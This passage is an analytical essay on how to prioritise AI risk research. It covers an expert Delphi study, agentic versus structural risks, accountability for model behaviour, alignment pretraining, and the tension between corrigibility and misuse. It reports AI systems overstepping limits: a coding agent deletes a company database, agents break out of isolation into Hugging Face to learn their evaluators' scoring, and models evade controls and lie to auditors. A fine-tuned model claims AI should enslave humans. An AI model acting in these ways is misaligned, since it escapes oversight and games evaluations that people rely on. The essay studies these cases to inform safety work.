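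The study's threshold for catastrophe matters more. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the study puts losses that a country recovers from in the same category as human extinction. Defenders of the agent picture can accept every number in the table and still say that misalignment is much more likely to do permanent harm. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, was about the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and the study doesn't contradict it.

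The severity ranking also calls for caution because a separate set of specialists judged each risk, as few as 34 for environmental harm. People who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. When everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list, over-reliance on AI came eighth, though it was twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues add that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

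The panel didn't agree on what misalignment is. Some members argued that AI has no real goals, and one of them said the harm comes from human values "imprinted into the model". Another panel member replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through a checklist it wrote itself, and was willing to call that pursuing a goal. The rounds ended eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that might have changed some answers.

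The study's panellists rated danger, not research effort, so their answers can't show directly whether any risk is neglected. Their claimed expertise is a weak hint, since almost twice as many claimed to know about misalignment (125) as about inequality and unemployment (66). But the researchers found panellists largely through AI conferences, publications and personal referrals, so they may have missed economists with long experience of studying unemployment.

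### Do other fields already do the work?

Researchers study many ordinary harms, such as over-reliance and accidents, and lawyers study discrimination and monopoly. MIT's study website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that structural problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on models. The people who know most about those subjects mostly work outside AI safety.

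The best argument for the field's present emphasis is therefore that hardly anyone outside AI research knows how to look for a hidden goal in a neural network, so if AI safety researchers don't do it, probably nobody will. A hospital that worries about deskilling can get help from people outside the field.

But outside fields mostly study the milder forms of these risks. A labour economist can measure whether companies that adopted AI last year hired fewer graduates. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether a government would go on serving its citizens once it no longer needed their work. Answering that takes economics, political science and a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and an economist who doubts the forecast has little reason to begin. If any non-agentic risks are neglected, they are most likely the extreme ones that no single field covers.

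Leaving structural risks to others also assumes that they can make AI companies change what they do. The panel thought that developers of general-purpose models and governments were mainly responsible for reducing the risks, while users and the public were the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues point out that this division is normal. Airline passengers don't inspect engines, and they are safe because standards, inspections and liability force manufacturers to be careful. For AI, such mechanisms are new or missing. MIT Sloan says the researchers will next examine whether companies' public documents show a response in proportion to the risks. That would be more direct evidence of whether the risks are neglected.

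### Who answers for what a model does?

Critics also worry that picturing AI systems as agents affects who gets the blame. Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* argues this by distinguishing safety from security. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. In computing, security means enforcing a policy that the system's owner has written. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether a society is safe from guns depends on its laws, its training and the people who own the guns.

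Singhal thinks AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly about security in this sense. The developer chooses which risks to track, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own precautions are good enough. If a model evades its controls, the framework treats this as something the model did. OpenAI's framework, for instance, treats a model's ability to copy itself as a concern whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative, so the description leaves out the person who gave the instructions.

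Suppose the developer of the bank's loan system tests whether the model deceives its overseers and finds that it doesn't. The developer can truthfully report that it has followed its framework, but the report won't cover what happens when every lender in the region uses the same model.

Singhal's account is less fair to the law as a whole. The EU's AI Act also puts duties on the organisations that use high-risk systems, and a revised EU directive treats AI systems as products whose makers can be liable for defects. Singhal acknowledges both but thinks they don't go far enough, because they don't trace a model's judgement back to the people who supplied its data and ranked its answers. That may be asking too much, since thousands of people rank a model's answers and few of them could have foreseen or prevented a particular failure. It seems more sensible to hold the company that hired them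 responsible.

Describing a system as an agent needn't excuse its maker. If a guard dog attacks strangers, saying that it wants to protect the yard helps a visitor predict what it will do, and also makes the owner more to blame for leaving the gate open. Similarly, a company whose own tests show that a model lies to auditors can't easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen the lie. Research on what models steer towards can therefore produce evidence against the companies that build them.

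This works only if someone connects the prediction to a decision. Singhal proposes that incident reports record who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. For the Hugging Face attack, such a report would record that the agents' goal was to learn how the evaluators scored them, which an engineer needs to know to prevent a repeat. It would also record what a court needs to know: who set the task, who gave the agents a way onto the internet, and who judged the isolation good enough.

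### Can writing about rogue AI make it come true?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about machines that turn on their makers. Some researchers worry that this teaches models to behave the same way. If so, the literature on misaligned agents might help produce them. The spread of Bing's hostile Sydney character is a small example of how this could happen.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied how much the training text discussed AI behaviour. Adding artificial documents in which AI behaves badly made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents in which AI behaves well reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training the models to be assistants weakened these effects but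 didn't remove them.

In a related experiment, which Singhal cites for a different purpose, researchers took a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained it further on a narrow set of examples of insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions then began to include malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The code examples did not mention enslaving anyone, so the idea probably came from the model's earlier training data.

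These results make the worry credible, but they don't support keeping quiet about misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues used models far smaller than the leading ones, and research papers are a tiny part of the training data for leading models compared with a century of science fiction. If researchers stopped publishing on deception, others would also find it harder to detect. Developers are best placed to act because they can leave some documents out of the training data and add others. The large drop in misalignment from adding good examples suggests that this could be cheap and effective.

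The finding also complicates the argument about framing. If a model behaves like a rogue agent because it was trained on text about rogue agents, people are responsible for the pattern, as Singhal would say, but the behaviour could be just as dangerous.

### When obedience makes misuse easier

Reducing one kind of risk can increase another. If engineers make an automated police force do exactly what its commander wants, it won't pursue its own goals, but it also won't refuse an order to arrest the opposition.

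Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a dilemma for very capable AI. If the system is misaligned, it may take control from people. If it follows its operators faithfully, they may use it to take control from everyone else. Seizing power takes many steps, and nobody could carry them out with a system that kept pursuing something different.

They find the same tension in current training methods. Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model better at explaining how to produce a poison, so only the harmlessness training prevents it. Users keep finding prompts that get around that training, and anyone who can retrain the model can undo it with a little further training.

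The conflict is sharpest over corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. Researchers who worry about misaligned agents want corrigibility because it lets developers repair a bad goal. But a thief who stole the model, or a general who took over the company, could use the same access to give it a worse goal. An AI that firmly refused to help with a coup would be harder to misuse, but also harder to correct if its idea of a coup turned out to be wrong.

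One solution in principle is an AI that serves the interests of everyone its actions affect, instead of only its owner's wishes. Its owner then couldn't turn it against outsiders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but point out that whoever controls the training can still overwrite those values.

They call their conclusion speculative, and it may overstate what an individual researcher contributes. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so companies will build them even without safety researchers' help. A researcher who makes models more obedient may therefore add little to the risk of misuse, and perhaps little to safety. Fewer customers would pay for deception detection, so working on it probably adds more to safety without helping a dictator much.

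Several measures affect both risks in the same direction, and most of them concern rules and incentives.

| Measure | Effect on risk from misaligned AI | Effect on risk from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI follow its operators more closely | Lower | Higher |
| Publishing a model's weights | Harder to keep the model aligned, but easier for outsiders to study it | More people can misuse it, but power is less concentrated |
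| Making models resist manipulative prompts | Little change, unless their goals were bad to begin with | Lower |
| Reducing races between companies or countries | Lower | Lower |
| Requiring outside risk assessments before release | Lower | Lower |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find some reason to favour social measures over narrowly technical ones. They add that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, because laws and institutions can do little about a powerful enough hostile system once it is at large. Rules aimed at misaligned AI therefore have to work before a system is released. These rules could also reduce some structural risks, since a company under less pressure to release a product has more time to find out how people will use it.

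### Where should the next researcher go?

A simple calculation with invented figures can help show what people disagree about. Suppose 900 people work on agentic risks, which have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and 50 people work on non-agentic risks, which have a 2 per cent chance of causing an equally bad one.

The first people to join a field usually take the most promising projects, so each later one adds less. If every doubling of the workforce removes the same share of the risk, the good that one more researcher does is proportional to

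$$V = \frac{p \times s \times t}{n}$$

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *s* is how bad it would be, *t* is how easy the risk is to reduce, and *n* is the number of people already working on it. With equal *s* and *t*, the next researcher is worth 10/900, or 0.011, on agentic risks and 2/50, or 0.04, on non-agentic ones. The second figure is 3.6 times the first. The new researcher should therefore work on non-agentic risks, although they are much less likely to cause a catastrophe, unless those risks are more than 3.6 times harder to reduce.

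This doesn't mean most people should switch. The advantage shrinks as researchers move, and it disappears when their numbers are proportional to the probabilities. That would put about 792 of the 950 people on agentic risks and 158 on the others.

The answer is also sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Value of the next researcher on non-agentic risks, compared with agentic ones |
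|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times |
| Non-agentic risks are twice as hard to reduce | 1.8 times |
| Another 200 people in other fields already work on them | 0.72 times |
| The harm is only a tenth as bad, because people would recover | 0.36 times |
| Returns fall more slowly, with the square root of the number of people | 0.85 times |

Any of the last three changes is enough to reverse the recommendation. It therefore matters whether economists and safety engineers count as working on the problem, since 130 of them would cancel the advantage in the example. Critics and defenders of the agent picture disagree mostly about the fourth row, which depends on whether people could recover from a catastrophe that was not any AI's goal.

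Nobody has good figures for how hard each risk is to reduce. The Delphi panel expected practical measures to cut the chance of catastrophe by nearly half for misalignment and by about two-fifths for concentration of power. This is weak evidence that the two are about equally tractable. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger risks have more room to fall, and they didn't ask which measures would work.

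The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. A neural network specialist who moved to labour policy would waste years of training, as would a labour economist who moved the other way. For an individual, that loss may well outweigh a factor of 3.6. The calculation is more useful to someone who funds new students or hires from several fields. A very small field may not have diminishing returns at all, since its fiftieth member might set up the shared database that the others need.

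### Four scenarios

How to divide effort also depends on whether advanced AI will be agentic by default and whether agents will seek power by default. These two questions give four scenarios, each of which calls for a different strategy.

| | Agents seek power by default | Agents don't seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI is agentic by default** | Don't build it | Treat AI systems as collaborators and concentrate on other risks |
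| **Advanced AI isn't agentic by default** | Don't build agents, and quickly develop defences against any that others build | Treat AI systems as tools and concentrate on misuse and other non-agentic risks |

If advanced AI is agentic and its agents seek power, building it leads to catastrophe unless something prevents it. The most useful work would then be persuading companies and countries to stop building it and verifying that they have stopped. If only agents are dangerous and people can do without them, the problem is that a single reckless developer could still build one. Others could then use powerful non-agentic systems, such as Drexler's services or LawZero's Predictor, to prepare a defence.

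If AI agents don't seek power, other dangers take priority. People might also have to ask whether AI agents deserve moral consideration. That question is less likely to arise if advanced AI consists of tools, and most of the remaining danger would then come from how people and institutions use them.

Companies already sell agents that work through long tasks, so the advice not to build agents comes late for those systems, but it is still timely for systems with lasting goals of their own. It remains unclear whether agents seek power by default, and the Hugging Face attack falls between the two columns of the table.

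Agency and power-seeking are also matters of degree, so the real situation may lie between the scenarios or differ between products. Research that measures how far agents go beyond their tasks is useful in all four scenarios because it helps people find out which one they are in. If agents don't seek more power when given longer tasks and wider access, a funder would have good reason to move money towards research on misuse and structural risks. If they do, the case for delaying more capable agents would become much stronger.
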